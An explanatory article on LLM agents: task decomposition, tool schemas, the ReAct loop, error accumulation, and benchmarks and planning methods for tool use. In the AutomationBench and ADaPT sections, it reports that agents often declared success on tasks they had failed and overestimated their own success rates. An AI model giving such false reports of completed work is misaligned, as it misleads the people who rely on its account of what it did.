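# Task decomposition, tool selection and the split between planning and execution in LLM agents

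## What does an agent decide each time it uses a tool?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. By itself, it cannot look up a price in a database or run a search. An LLM agent is a language model that runs in a loop, where it can request such operations and read the results. These operations, called tools, are functions outside the model, such as a search engine, a database query or a calculator. To answer a question with tools, the agent has to break the question into subtasks (parts small enough to hand to one tool or to another component), pick a tool for each one, and fill in the details of every request.

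Developers can leave all of this to one model or split it, often between a planner that decides the subtasks and their order and an executor that turns each subtask into tool calls. Whether this split makes the agent more accurate depends on what happens inside a single step, meaning one tool call and its result.

### Tools, schemas and calls

A model knows a tool only through its schema, a machine-readable description of the tool's name, its purpose and the parameters it accepts. A parameter is a slot in the schema, and an argument is the value that goes into the slot for one call. Here is a schema for a tool that reads one column of a table, in the general format that OpenAI's *Function calling* guide for developers sets out:

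```
{
  "name": "GetValue",
  "description": "Returns the values in one column of the current table.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {"column": {"type": "string"}},
    "required": ["column"]
  }
}
```

A tool call is a short piece of structured text that names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as `GetValue` with `column` set to `price`. The model writes this text but, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, never runs anything itself and never receives the code behind the tool. The runtime, an ordinary program around the model, reads the call, runs the function and adds the output, called the observation, to the model's input. The model then either writes another call or gives its answer.

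OpenAI inserts tool schemas into the model's input, where they count against the limit on input length and increase the cost.

### The loop and its origin

Most agents still repeat a cycle of thinking, calling a tool and observing the result, a pattern that goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). *ReAct* starts from a standard description in which an agent at time t has a context cₜ, which holds every observation and action so far. The agent chooses its next action aₜ from a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), which assigns a probability to each possible action given that context. *ReAct* enlarges the set of possible actions from A, the calls the environment accepts, to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An action from L, called a "thought", only adds text to the context, so the agent can use a written plan or a note about the last result when it chooses its next call. A thought has no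 effect on the outside world and returns no observation.

Yao and colleagues tested the idea by showing PaLM-540B, a Google model, a few worked examples and then a new question. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, the model could search for a page, look up a string on it, or finish with an answer. ReAct got 27.4% of answers exactly right, compared with 25.7% when the thoughts were deleted from the examples. Reasoning without tools did best, at 29.4%. On FEVER, where the task is to verify a claim, ReAct scored 60.9%, compared with 58.9% without thoughts and 56.3% without tools. The large gains came in simulated environments that need many actions. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the best ReAct prompt succeeded in 71% of games and the best prompt without thoughts in 45%.

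*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) has since disputed the ALFWorld result. It attributes the performance to how closely the worked examples resemble the task, not to the alternation of thoughts and actions or the content of the thoughts. If that is right, the original numbers are weak evidence that thinking before each call helps. The loop is still in use, however. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, describe ReAct as the canonical control loop for agents that rely on prompting alone, and the interfaces of OpenAI and Anthropic both implement a loop of the same shape. OpenAI also keeps the thoughts in the loop, requiring developers who use its reasoning models to send the model's earlier reasoning back with each tool's output.

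### One question, five calls

One task can have several solutions. *TUMS* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system with a separate component for writing tool arguments, illustrates this with a question about the least it would cost to spend eight nights in an Airbnb listing named "Bright, modern room with panoramic window", in the New York neighbourhood of Maspeth. The question follows a template from *ToolQA* (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 1,530 questions, nearly all of which a model can answer only by consulting outside data. The data here is a table of 102,599 rows.

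One route uses narrow tools that each perform a single operation. The calls below use ToolQA's notation, with the tool's name before the bracket and its arguments inside. The column names and the price of 120 dollars are illustrative.

| Step | What to do next | Call | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the listings | `LoadDB[airbnb]` | Table loaded, with a list of its columns |
| 2 | Find the room | `FilterDB[NAME=Bright, modern room with panoramic window, neighbourhood=Maspeth]` | One row left |
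| 3 | Read the nightly price | `GetValue[price]` | 120 |
| 4 | Multiply by eight nights | `Calculate[120*8]` | 960 |
| 5 | Answer | `Finish[960]` | None |

(A single database query could do most of this work in one call.)

Later steps depend on earlier ones. The agent learns the column names for step 2 from the observation in step 1, and the 120 in step 4 does not appear in the question. The room's name also contains a comma, which this notation uses to separate filter conditions, so a runtime that simply splits the text at commas would misread a call that looks reasonable.

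### Three decisions inside one step

Each row of the table bundles several choices. Cao and Liu (2026), in *PSE*, a framework for testing agents, pull them apart into three functions. Let h be the history of the interaction so far, D the list of tools available at that moment, and σ(u) the schema of a tool u. Then:

- **next action:** z = P(h)
- **tool:** u = S(h, D)
- **arguments:** θ = E(h, u, σ(u))

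P stands for planning, S for selection and E for execution, which here means only writing the arguments. In step 3 of the example, the agent decides to make another call rather than stop (P), picks `GetValue` (S) and writes the argument `price` (E).

In ordinary tool calling, the model makes all three decisions in one output. If its response includes a call, the tool's name and arguments arrive together in one block. The probability of the whole output is still the product of three factors: the probability of calling a tool, the probability of choosing this tool given that decision, and the probability of these arguments given the tool. When the work is split, a different model, or the same model with a different prompt, supplies each factor. Developers can also make some of the decisions themselves. For example, OpenAI offers a setting that forces a call to a particular function, so the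 model only writes the arguments.

Agent designs divide the decisions involved in using a tool differently. Cao and Liu's planner chooses whether to search for more tools, use one it already has, or finish, but it never writes out the subtask. In TUMS, one component writes out the subtask and picks the tool, and another supplies the arguments. "Planning" in one paper can therefore include much of what counts as selection in another, which makes their results hard to compare directly.

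Each decision can go wrong. Stopping after step 3 and answering 120 is a planning error, and searching the wrong source is a selection error. When Zhuang and colleagues ran a ReAct agent on GPT-3.5, its mistakes on Airbnb questions tended to involve searching a collection of personal diary entries. Argument errors were the most common kind, making up 48% of the 436 errors they counted on the harder questions. These errors can also go unnoticed. If the agent asks for the column with the minimum number of nights, `GetValue` returns a number, `Calculate` multiplies it by eight, and the agent reports a wrong price with no error message.

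### How errors accumulate

The simplest model of a chain of tool calls assumes that each call succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened before, so all n calls succeed with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.95, eight calls all succeed about 66% of the time, and fourteen calls all succeed less than half the time. For eight calls to all succeed 95% of the time, p would have to be about 0.994.

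Real agents depart from this formula, first because they can recover from errors. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors that agents made while operating desktop software and websites, and found that the agents corrected 725 of them without help. They corrected 55% on the desktop tasks and 33% on the web tasks, though the two groups used different models, and the web records had no screenshots that could show a recovery. If an agent repairs a share r of its errors, the chance of success per call rises from p to p + (1 − p)r. With p = 0.95 and r = 0.5, the chance that eight calls all succeed rises from 0.66 to about 0.82. This estimate is generous, since repairs require further calls that can also fail, and clicks on a screen are not quite the same as calls with a schema.

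The formula also fails because one error can cause others. In the first ReAct agents, Yao and colleagues found that searches returning nothing useful accounted for 23% of the failures they examined on HotpotQA, and that the model struggled to recover from them. It also got stuck repeating its own earlier thoughts and actions. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the term "self-conditioning" for the tendency of earlier errors in the context to cause later ones. In a manual reading of failed runs, roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are rough because people can often disagree about whether a step in such a task was correct.

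In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs back to the earliest fault that led to the failure. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. These results don't conflict with the recovery rates above, because a study of failed runs leaves out every run that an agent rescued. The annotator was also a language model, and only one instance read each run.

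The estimate pⁿ can be wrong when errors are dependent. Suppose that 95% of all calls succeed, but every failed call falls in the same 5% of runs. Then 95% of eight-call runs have no errors, rather than the 66% that pⁿ predicts, and every call fails in the remaining runs. So a developer can't work out how often an agent will finish a long task from the average success rate per call alone, which is what many tests report.

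### Why split the work, and why not

One argument for separate components is that each gets a shorter prompt with a single job. A model that only writes table filters doesn't need a calculator's schema or instructions about when to stop. The other argument is that a developer can specialise each component, by giving it its own instructions or by putting a strong model on the hard decision and a cheap one on the rest. He et al., for instance, use one procedure for the arguments of simple tools and a longer one for database queries.

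The drawback of splitting these decisions is that information can be lost at the handover. Cao and Liu's three functions avoid this because each takes the full history h, but their prompts stay long. In TUMS, the component that writes arguments gets only the tool and the subtask. In step 4 of the Airbnb example, it could not act on the subtask "multiply the nightly price by eight", because the price, 120, is in an observation it never receives. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long puzzles and algorithmic tasks that models solve without tools, describes the extreme case, in which each step runs in complete isolation and a local error becomes irreversible because no later step has the information needed to detect it. Every split design therefore has to compromise to some extent between short prompts and complete ones.

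The remaining objection is that separate components require more calls to the model. The first four steps of the example take four model outputs in the ordinary loop, but twelve with a separate component for each of the three decisions. Each extra output adds delay, expense and another chance of error. If a single model gets 95% of its tool calls entirely right, three components with independent errors would each have to be right about 98.3% of the time to match it.

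## How is accuracy measured on questions that need tools?

The simplest way to measure an agent's accuracy is to give it questions with known answers and count how many it gets right. But a wrong answer doesn't show whether the agent planned badly, picked the wrong tool or gave the tool a bad argument. Some researchers therefore score these decisions separately. Others check what the agent changed in the systems it worked on, and a run can do well on one of these measures and fail on another.

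### ToolQA: counting right answers

ToolQA, the source of the Airbnb question, measures final-answer accuracy, which is the share of questions answered correctly. Zhuang and colleagues built it because older question sets could not distinguish a model that used its tools from one that remembered the answer. On HotpotQA, for example, PaLM-540B scored slightly higher without tools than with ReAct, so a higher score there does not necessarily mean better tool use.

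The questions draw on eight datasets. The scores below are from 2023, for GPT-3.5 in a ReAct loop.

| Dataset | Contents | Entries | Questions (easy / hard) | Right answers (easy / hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | Table of flights | 4,078,318 | 100 / 100 | 48.0% / 5.0% |
| Coffee | Table of coffee data | 5,746 | 100 / 130 | 81.0% / 17.7% |
| Yelp | Table of businesses | 150,346 | 100 / 100 | 64.0% / 8.0% |
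| Airbnb | Table of listings | 102,599 | 100 / 100 | 29.0% / 7.0% |
| DBLP | Graph of authors and papers | 553,320 | 100 / 100 | 23.0% / 5.0% |
| SciREX | Scientific papers | 438 | 100 / 100 | 2.0% / 8.0% |
| Agenda | Invented diary entries | 10,000 | 100 / 100 | 24.0% / 7.0% |
| GSM8K | Maths word problems | None | 100 / 0 | 23.0% / none |

The agent has 13 tools. Three handle tables (`LoadDB`, `FilterDB` and `GetValue`), four explore the graph, and two search the diary and the papers. The other four are a calculator, a Python interpreter, a SQL interpreter and `Finish`.

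Zhuang and colleagues had ChatGPT propose question templates, such as one asking whether a given flight was cancelled or diverted. They kept the templates that a model could answer from the data but not from memory, and filled in the blanks with values from the datasets. For each template, they also wrote code that runs a correct chain of tools to compute the answer. Easy questions need a single piece of information, while hard ones need an average, a comparison or some other operation over several pieces. An answer counts as right if it exactly matches the computed one after both are put in the same format, whatever tools the agent used.

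Averaged over the datasets, GPT-3.5 with ReAct answered 36.75% of easy questions and 8.24% of hard ones correctly. ChatGPT without tools got only 5.6% and 2.0%, so the questions do need tools, as Zhuang and colleagues intended. With ReAct, the older GPT-3 did better than GPT-3.5 on easy questions (43.1%) but worse on hard ones (5.1%). Zhuang and colleagues guess that success depends mostly on copying the format of the example calls for easy questions, and on reasoning for hard ones.

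These scores are out of date, but ToolQA stayed in use, and He and colleagues tested TUMS on it in 2025. ToolQA is probably less effective now at preventing models from answering from memory. Its flight and coffee tables were included because they were newer than the training data of the models of the time, but models trained since then may have seen them. Anyone who runs ToolQA on a current model should also run it without tools, to see how much the model already knows.

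### Scoring the tools and the arguments

Final-answer accuracy counts a nearly correct run as wrong. The Airbnb question can show how the alternatives score different runs. The room costs 120 dollars a night, so the right answer for eight nights is 960. Suppose the reference solution is the chain `LoadDB`, `FilterDB`, `GetValue`, `Calculate`, not counting the final `Finish`. Agent A follows this chain but reads the minimum number of nights, which is 2, instead of the price, and answers 16. Agent B fetches the price with one SQL query, multiplies it by eight and answers 960.

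The usual score for tool selection is F1, which combines two fractions. Precision P is the share of the agent's tools that appear in the reference, and recall R is the share of the reference tools that the agent used. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

which is high only if both fractions are high. Agent A used exactly the reference tools, so its F1 is 1. Agent B used `SQLInterpreter` and `Calculate`. One of its two tools is in the reference, so P = 1/2, and it used one of the four reference tools, so R = 1/4. Its F1 is 0.33.

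The same formula works for links between tools (did `FilterDB` feed `GetValue`?) and for arguments. An argument counts as right only if the tool, the parameter's name and the value all match. If each call has one argument, the two agents score as follows:

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Wrong (16) | Right (960) |
| F1 for tools | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| F1 for links between tools | 1.00 | 0.00 |
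| F1 for parameter names | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| F1 for arguments with values | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Agent A scores higher than Agent B on every component measure but gives the wrong answer. Agent B loses marks only because it took a valid route that differs from the reference. This is a serious flaw when a researcher compares agents with different tools or ways of planning, since one may score higher just because it resembles the reference more. The argument score also counts Agent A's one mistake twice, because `Calculate` received the wrong number from `GetValue`.

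These F1 measures come from *TaskBench*, a set of 17,331 requests that Shen, Song and colleagues (2023) built. They drew a graph showing which tools can follow which, sampled parts of it, and had GPT-4 write a request that the tools in each part would satisfy, along with the steps and the arguments. The tools are AI models from the Hugging Face platform, multimedia tools such as video editors, and everyday services such as web search and shopping.

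Shen and colleagues score task decomposition with ROUGE, which counts the words and word sequences that the agent's list of steps shares with the reference list. ROUGE therefore gives a good plan a lower score if its wording differs from the reference, and it can score a bad plan fairly well if many of the words match.

On the Hugging Face tools, GPT-4 had an F1 of 81.5% for selecting tools but only 54.7% for the links between them. Its F1 was 77.3% for parameter names and 60.9% when the values also had to match. Shen and colleagues found that their measures agreed well with human ratings, with an average Kendall's τ (a rank correlation) of 0.89. GPT-4 scored highest on these tools, but it had also written the reference solutions, which may have raised its scores.

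Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Planning, Creation, Usage*, go further in isolating the decisions. Their benchmark, UltraTool, has 5,824 examples in 22 domains, starting from requests that experts wrote, and 2,032 tools. It also tests whether a model notices that a tool is missing and can design one. The parts that match the decisions of an ordinary agent are these:

- **Planning:** the model gets only the request and writes a plan in plain language. GPT-4 grades the plan from 1 to 10, with a reference plan to compare it to.
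- **Selection:** the model gets the correct plan and eight tools, some of them irrelevant, and picks a tool for each step.
- **Argument filling:** the model gets the correct plan and the correct tools, and writes the arguments.

GPT-4 scored 74.1% on planning and 83.3% on arguments in the English version. It scored 88.7% on selection when Huang and colleagues marked each step separately and 79.3% when they marked all the steps of a request together.

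Their argument score uses Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character edits that turn one string into another. They chose it because people can write the same value in many ways. But it also gives high scores to wrong values that look similar to the right one. A date that is off by one day differs from the right one in one character out of ten, so it would score about 90%, even though the call would return data for the wrong day.

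The bigger limitation is that UltraTool gives each stage the correct output of the previous stage. If an agent's plan for the Airbnb question leaves out the multiplication, its planning score drops, but the selection stage starts from the correct plan, so the model can still pick `Calculate` and get full marks for selection. In a real run, the agent would answer 120. The tools are also only descriptions and can't be run, so the agent gets no observation that might alert it to a mistake. UltraTool can show which decisions a model makes badly in isolation, but not how far an error spreads or how often the agent repairs it.

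### Judges and live tools

In 2025 several groups began testing agents on working tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. MCP lets a program called a server offer its tools to any compatible agent. The groups had to find new ways of scoring because a single reference chain is of little use when there are hundreds of tools and many valid routes.

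One option is to use a language model as judge, as *MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) does for 104 tasks on 28 servers with 250 tools. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the tasks from chains of tools that fit together, then reworded them as vague requests that name no tools. Each task comes with ten irrelevant servers, which add over 100 tools.

Simple rules check whether the tool in each call exists, whether the arguments fit the schema and whether the call runs. The judge, again o4-mini by default, then reads the task, the agent's answer and a summary of the run. It rates six qualities, including how well the agent fulfilled the task, how suitable its tools were and how accurate its arguments were.

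GPT-5, the best of 20 models in August 2025, wrote arguments that fitted the schema in 99.3% of its calls, but it scored 0.677 out of 1 for fulfilling the task. A call can fit the schema and still be wrong for the task. For example, Agent A's request for the minimum number of nights would pass all the rules because that column exists.

The overall score in MCP-Bench hides some of this gap. It is the plain average of four groups of measures, and one group consists of the rule checks, so a model gets almost a quarter of the total just for making well-formed calls that run. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model, scores 0.428 overall, although none of its six judged scores is above 0.352. Without the rule checks, its overall score would drop to about 0.26, and GPT-5's would drop from 0.749 to about 0.67.

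The order of the criteria in the prompt can change a judge's ratings, so Wang and colleagues shuffle the order five times and average the ratings. Averaging reduces random variation, but it can't remove a bias that is present in all five ratings.

Luo, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *MCP-Universe*, reject LLM judges. They argue that a judge's knowledge is fixed while many tasks depend on live data, and that judges favour certain styles of writing. They wrote 84 programs to check the answers to their 231 tasks, which span 11 servers with 133 tools. Some programs check an answer's format, some compare it with a fixed fact, and more than half fetch the current answer, such as the price of a flight on a future date, when grading.

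*LiveMCPBench* (Mo, 2025), by contrast, uses an LLM judge to cope with changing data and tasks that have several valid solutions. The objection that a judge's knowledge is fixed is weaker if the judge can read what the tools returned, but the judge then relies on the agent having looked in the right place.

GPT-5 again did best in MCP-Universe, completing 43.7% of tasks in August 2025. Partial credit and full completion can rank two models in opposite orders, even when the same programs mark the same tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 passed more checks of every type (format, fixed facts and live data) than Grok-4, and on average it passed 50.6% of the checks in a task, compared with 49.0% for Grok-4. But Grok-4 completed 33.3% of the tasks and Claude 29.4%.

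Live servers also make a test hard to reproduce, because it depends on remote services staying available. *MCPAgentBench*, another set of tasks from 2025, runs its servers locally for this reason.

### Checking the final state

A simulated environment avoids both live data and judges, since a program can inspect everything the agent left behind. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) uses this approach for office work. Both authors work at Zapier, which sells software for connecting business applications. The benchmark simulates 47 applications, including email, calendars, spreadsheets and customer databases, with about 500 API endpoints (an endpoint is an address that accepts one kind of request). The agent gets one tool to search endpoint descriptions and another to send requests. The grader ignores the order of the calls and the agent's closing message.

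Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* gives an example. The agent has to mark a sales deal as won and notify the right team. Three deals have nearly identical names, the spreadsheets contain outdated exchange rates and customer categories, and the rule about whom to notify is in an old email. Six conditions decide the result:

- The right deal, and not one with a similar name, has the status "Closed Won".
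- The executive team has an email with the deal's name, the right amount in dollars and the customer's current category.
- The support escalation team has an email with the same details.
- Three other teams have received no notice (one condition for each).

Suppose an agent does everything correctly but also sends the notice to the general sales team as a precaution. It meets five of the six conditions, so it would score 83% with partial credit, but it fails the official measure, which requires all six. Its closing message could truthfully list every required action, so a judge that read only that message would have little reason to mark it down.

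Agents' own reports are also unreliable in practice. Shepard and Salimans examined failed runs and found that the model had declared success in 72% of Claude Opus's failures, 84% of GPT-5.4's and 91% of Gemini's.

The best model completed 9.9% of the tasks when the benchmark came out in April 2026. By late November, the top score on Zapier's leaderboard was 56.3%. The leaderboard now uses version 1.0.6 of the benchmark, so changes to the tasks may explain part of the rise. The best scores vary by department, from 43% in human resources to 68% in marketing and operations.

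The result depends heavily on how one counts. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, runs Zapier's private tasks but gives credit for parts of a task. Its main score is the share of objectives that a model completes without breaking any of the task's prohibitions (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In late November, Gemini 4 Neon led the company's *AutomationBench-AA* with 79.3%, and it completed 94% of the objectives if one ignored the prohibitions. Scores of 94%, 79% and 56% are therefore all at or near the top on the same private benchmark, but only the 56% shows how often somebody could have left the agent to finish the job.

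Checks of the final state also have limits. They work only where a program can decide what is correct, so Shepard and Salimans require every judgement to end in a recorded change, such as a new status or score. Language models generated the tasks, and people inspected only samples, so faulty tasks may have caused some failures.

### Comparing one score with another

A score depends on both the model and the agent program that runs it. Luo and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 model scored 26.4% with a ReAct loop and 31.6% with OpenAI's own software kit. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 29.4% with ReAct and 26.4% with the commercial agent Cursor. A paper that compares its new planner with another paper's published score may therefore be measuring the difference between two agent programs.

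Small differences in score may also be due to chance. With 231 tasks, the standard error of a score near 30% is about three percentage points, and the gap between ReAct and Cursor is seven tasks. Zapier notes that repeated runs on AutomationBench usually differ by less than 1%, but those runs use the same tasks, and a different set could change which model scores higher. At launch, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had nearly equal scores, 9.9% and 9.6%, but each failed about 70% of the tasks that the other solved.

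Results reported under the same benchmark name can come from different tests. Zapier ranks models on private tasks that it has made harder in additional ways, whereas *AssetForge* (2026), which presents a method for producing training tasks, reports results on the 600 public ones. Results can also vary with the model used as the judge or simulated user. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on an open model, used DeepSeek V4 Flash for both roles on VitaBench, a test built on everyday services, and warns that its results are not directly comparable with earlier published ones.

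To measure how an error in one decision affects the outcome, a researcher has to change only that decision and measure the final result again. Shepard and Salimans did something close to this when they checked that their tasks were solvable. They gave models a hint sheet that named the endpoints to call and offered clues about the parameters, but not their values. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 1.5% of the tasks on the launch leaderboard, while small models such as Haiku scored around 80–100% with the hints. Knowing what to call evidently matters a great deal, but the hints helped with the plan, the tools and the arguments at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

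## How does an agent break a question into subtasks?

Shepard and Salimans's hint sheets listed the endpoints that small models should call. Without such help, an agent has to work out the subtasks itself. It can write an ordered list, split large subtasks into smaller ones to form a tree, or make a graph of which subtasks need which results. The form affects which calls can run at the same time and how much work the agent has to redo after a failure.

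### Lists and trees

In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) had a model list easier subproblems and then solve them in order. Each new prompt contained the earlier subproblems with their answers, and the last subproblem was the original question. They compared this with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning in one go. On SCAN, a test of translating commands such as "run left and walk" into sequences of actions, a version of GPT-3 got 99.7% of the long commands right with least-to-most prompting and 16.2% with chain-of-thought prompting. Both prompts contained the same examples of how to translate a command.

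The list helped less when the model had to join the last letters of twelve words, with 74.0% right compared with 31.8% without it. In most of the remaining errors, the model dropped or doubled a letter when it added a new one to its earlier result. Very few errors were wrong letters, so the main difficulty was combining the answers.

Splitting subtasks into smaller subtasks produces a tree. In *Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), a "decomposer" model writes one sub-question at a time and names a handler to answer it. A handler can be a model with its own prompt, an ordinary program such as a search engine, another decomposer, or the same decomposer again. To reverse a long list of words, for example, the decomposer cuts the list in half, calls itself on each half until the pieces are about three words long, and joins the reversed halves in the opposite order.

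Khot and colleagues also tested whether the separate prompts were necessary. On a task of picking out and joining letters, a single chain-of-thought prompt containing the whole procedure did worse than the same procedure divided among several prompts. This is fairly good evidence that separation itself helped the models of 2022, though the task doesn't require a language model.

### Graphs of calls

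In a plain list, every subtask waits for the one before it, even if it doesn't need that one's result. *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by having ChatGPT write down the dependencies. Each entry in the plan has a task name, an identifying number, the numbers of the tasks it depends on, and the arguments. The tasks in the paper were jobs for AI models, such as detecting a pose in a photo, but the format works for any tools.

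An example from Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, is the question of whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees. In a slightly simplified version of HuggingGPT's format, with made-up tool names, the plan could look like this:

```
[{"task": "find", "id": 1, "dep": [-1], "args": {"name": "Google"}},
 {"task": "find", "id": 2, "dep": [-1], "args": {"name": "Instagram"}},
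 {"task": "get_parent", "id": 3, "dep": [2], "args": {"company": "resource-2"}},
 {"task": "compare_employees", "id": 4, "dep": [1, 3],
  "args": {"companies": ["resource-1", "resource-3"]}}]
```

The value -1 means the task depends on no other task. The runtime replaces the placeholder `resource-2` with the output of task 2 once that output exists, so the model can write the whole plan before Instagram's owner has been found.

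Otani and colleagues describe such a plan as a directed acyclic graph G = (V, E). The nodes V are the tool calls and the edges E are the dependencies between them. "Acyclic" means that no call depends on its own result, directly or through other calls. Two numbers summarise the shape:

- **depth d:** the number of calls in the longest chain of dependent calls
- **breadth b:** the average number of calls per level of depth, b = |V| / d

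Here the longest chain is 2 → 3 → 4, so d = 3. There are four calls, so b = 4/3. A runtime that runs independent calls together can finish in three rounds instead of four. In the Airbnb question, each of the four calls before `Finish` needs the previous one, so d = 4, b = 1, and no calls can run together. Breadth saves time, but it doesn't reduce the number of calls that have to succeed.

The graph depends on the tools as well as the question. The last call above compares the employee numbers by itself. If the only tool read one company's number at a time, the plan would need two more calls, giving |V| = 6, d = 4 and b = 1.5.

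Models in 2023 struggled to write correct graphs. On 46 complex requests with plans by human experts, GPT-4 got 58.3% of the graph plans and 41.4% of the sequential plans right, even though Shen and colleagues checked only the task types, not their arguments. Good plans also did not always produce good results. When people rated the system on 130 other requests, with GPT-3.5 in control, 91.2% of the plans passed, but the system resolved only 63.1% of the requests.

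### ADaPT: splitting only after a failure

All these methods split a task before anyone knows whether it needs splitting. Prasad, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *ADAPT*, reversed the order, so that the agent tries the whole task first. Their algorithm takes a task, the current depth k (which starts at 1) and a maximum depth d_max, and works as follows:

1. If k is greater than d_max, report failure.
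2. Give the task to the executor, a ReAct loop that ends by declaring the task completed or failed.
3. If the executor declares success, report success and stop.
4. Otherwise, ask the planner for a short plan, usually of three to five subtasks, joined by AND or OR.
5. Run the same algorithm on each subtask at depth k + 1, and combine the results according to the AND or OR.

Suppose the task is to put a clean mug on a desk in an unfamiliar house. If the executor fails, the planner splits the task into "find and take a mug AND clean it AND put it on the desk". If the executor then can't find a mug, the planner splits only that subtask, into "look on the countertop OR in the cabinet OR in the drawer". The agent looks in the cabinet only if the countertop has no mug. Cleaning the mug stays a single subtask unless the executor fails at that too.

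Prasad and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 on ALFWorld's household games, on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and on TextCraft, a game they wrote in which the agent crafts an item from ingredients that may need crafting first. The table gives the share of tasks completed. In Reflexion, the model writes notes on what went wrong and then retries the whole task.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
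|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 43.3% | 32.0% | 19.0% |
| Fixed plan, then execution | 43.3% | 17.0% | 27.0% |
| Reflexion | 57.5% | 35.0% | 32.0% |
| ADaPT | 71.6% | 44.0% | 52.0% |

ADaPT made about as many model calls as Reflexion, so extra computation alone doesn't explain its lead. It also split harder tasks further: in TextCraft, it used an average of 1.9 levels of decomposition for recipes two levels deep and 2.8 for recipes three levels deep. On the three-level recipes, ReAct succeeded 1.8% of the time and ADaPT 38.7%.

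The evidence for these gains is limited. Each result comes from a single run, and WebShop had only 100 test tasks, which gives a standard error of about five points. TextCraft suits the method unusually well because its tasks are built as trees. The planner also had worked examples of how to split tasks in each environment. The gain was smaller with a better executor. When the ALFWorld executor had a stronger prompt, ADaPT's lead over ReAct fell from 28.3 points to 23.1.

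A more basic problem is that ADaPT splits a task only if the executor reports failure. On WebShop, the model's estimate of its own success rate was more than 30 points too high, so ADaPT often stopped when it should have kept splitting. Newer models have the same problem. In most of the failed AutomationBench runs, the model reported success, so ADaPT would not have split those tasks. Trying the whole task first is also risky if the tools change things. A failed search for a mug does little harm, but a failed attempt at office work may already have sent an email to the wrong team.

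### TaReD: subtasks that the tools can carry out

An agent can break a question into subtasks that sound reasonable but can't be executed. For the Airbnb question, one such subtask is "look up the total price for eight nights", because the table holds only nightly prices. Another is "ask the host about a discount for long stays", because no tool in ToolQA can send a message. In other cases the tool exists but isn't ready to use, for instance because it requires a login and the plan has no subtask for logging in.

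*TaReD* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise by describing each tool's inputs, outputs, preconditions (what must be true before the call) and effects (what the call changes). A decomposition fits the tools if each subtask at the bottom of the tree has a tool that can do it and each call's preconditions hold when the call runs. The order of the subtasks therefore matters as much as the subtasks themselves. The same condition applies to robots. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings, stresses that the state in which one skill ends must satisfy the preconditions of the next.

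The obvious remedy is to show the planner all the tools, but there may be hundreds. TaReD instead sorts them into a tree of categories, which an AI agent drew up in advance from the tools' documentation. Categories have short summaries, and the full schemas appear only at the ends of the branches. To add a deadline from an email to a to-do list, for example, the agent proceeds like this:

1. It reads category summaries, starting at the top, until it knows that there are tools for reading email and for creating to-do items.
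2. It judges whether it can do the task directly. This one spans two applications, so it splits it into "find the deadline in the email" and "create the to-do item", and notes that the second subtask needs the date from the first.
3. It takes the email subtask, looks further down that branch, and decides that this subtask is simple enough to execute.
4. Only now does it read the full schema of the email tool, write the arguments and make the call.
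5. It stores the result and passes only the date to the second subtask, not the whole email.
6. If a subtask fails, control returns to the task above it, where the agent can revise the remaining plan.

Mao and colleagues tested this on difficult tasks from AppWorld, a simulation of nine applications with 457 tools, using GPT-5.6 Luna for every method. TaReD completed 69.3% of the tasks, compared with 51.3% for ReAct, 46.7% for ADaPT and 29.3% for Plan-and-Solve, which writes a complete plan and then follows it. Their headline gain of "up to 40 percentage points" is over Plan-and-Solve, and the gain over ReAct is 18 points. Each AppWorld scenario comes in several variants, and TaReD completed every variant in 48% of the scenarios, compared with 26% for ReAct.

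That comparison mixes two differences. The three rival methods had to work with a small set of tools that a model had picked at the start, while TaReD could look for more at any time. An ablation separates the two by keeping TaReD's way of splitting tasks and changing only what the agent knows about the tools:

| What the agent knows about the tools | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Small set chosen at the start | 51.3% |
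| Short descriptions of all 457 tools | 52.0% |
| Small set that the agent can extend | 58.7% |
| Tree of categories | 69.3% |

With the small fixed set, TaReD's recursion completed exactly as many tasks as plain ReAct. By itself, splitting tasks into a tree therefore did not increase the number of completed tasks, and the whole improvement depended on better information about the tools. Similarly, ADaPT had a large lead over ReAct in 2023 but none on these harder tasks with a much stronger model.

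Missing tools are part of the explanation. In 12% of the tasks, Mao and colleagues found strong evidence that the set chosen at the start lacked a tool the agent needed, and these cases made up about a quarter of the failures. But the agent also did poorly when it was given descriptions of all 457 tools, so that none were missing. Mao and colleagues think the long list distracted it. With the tree, the agent saw information on only 7.4% of the tools, or about 34, in an average run.

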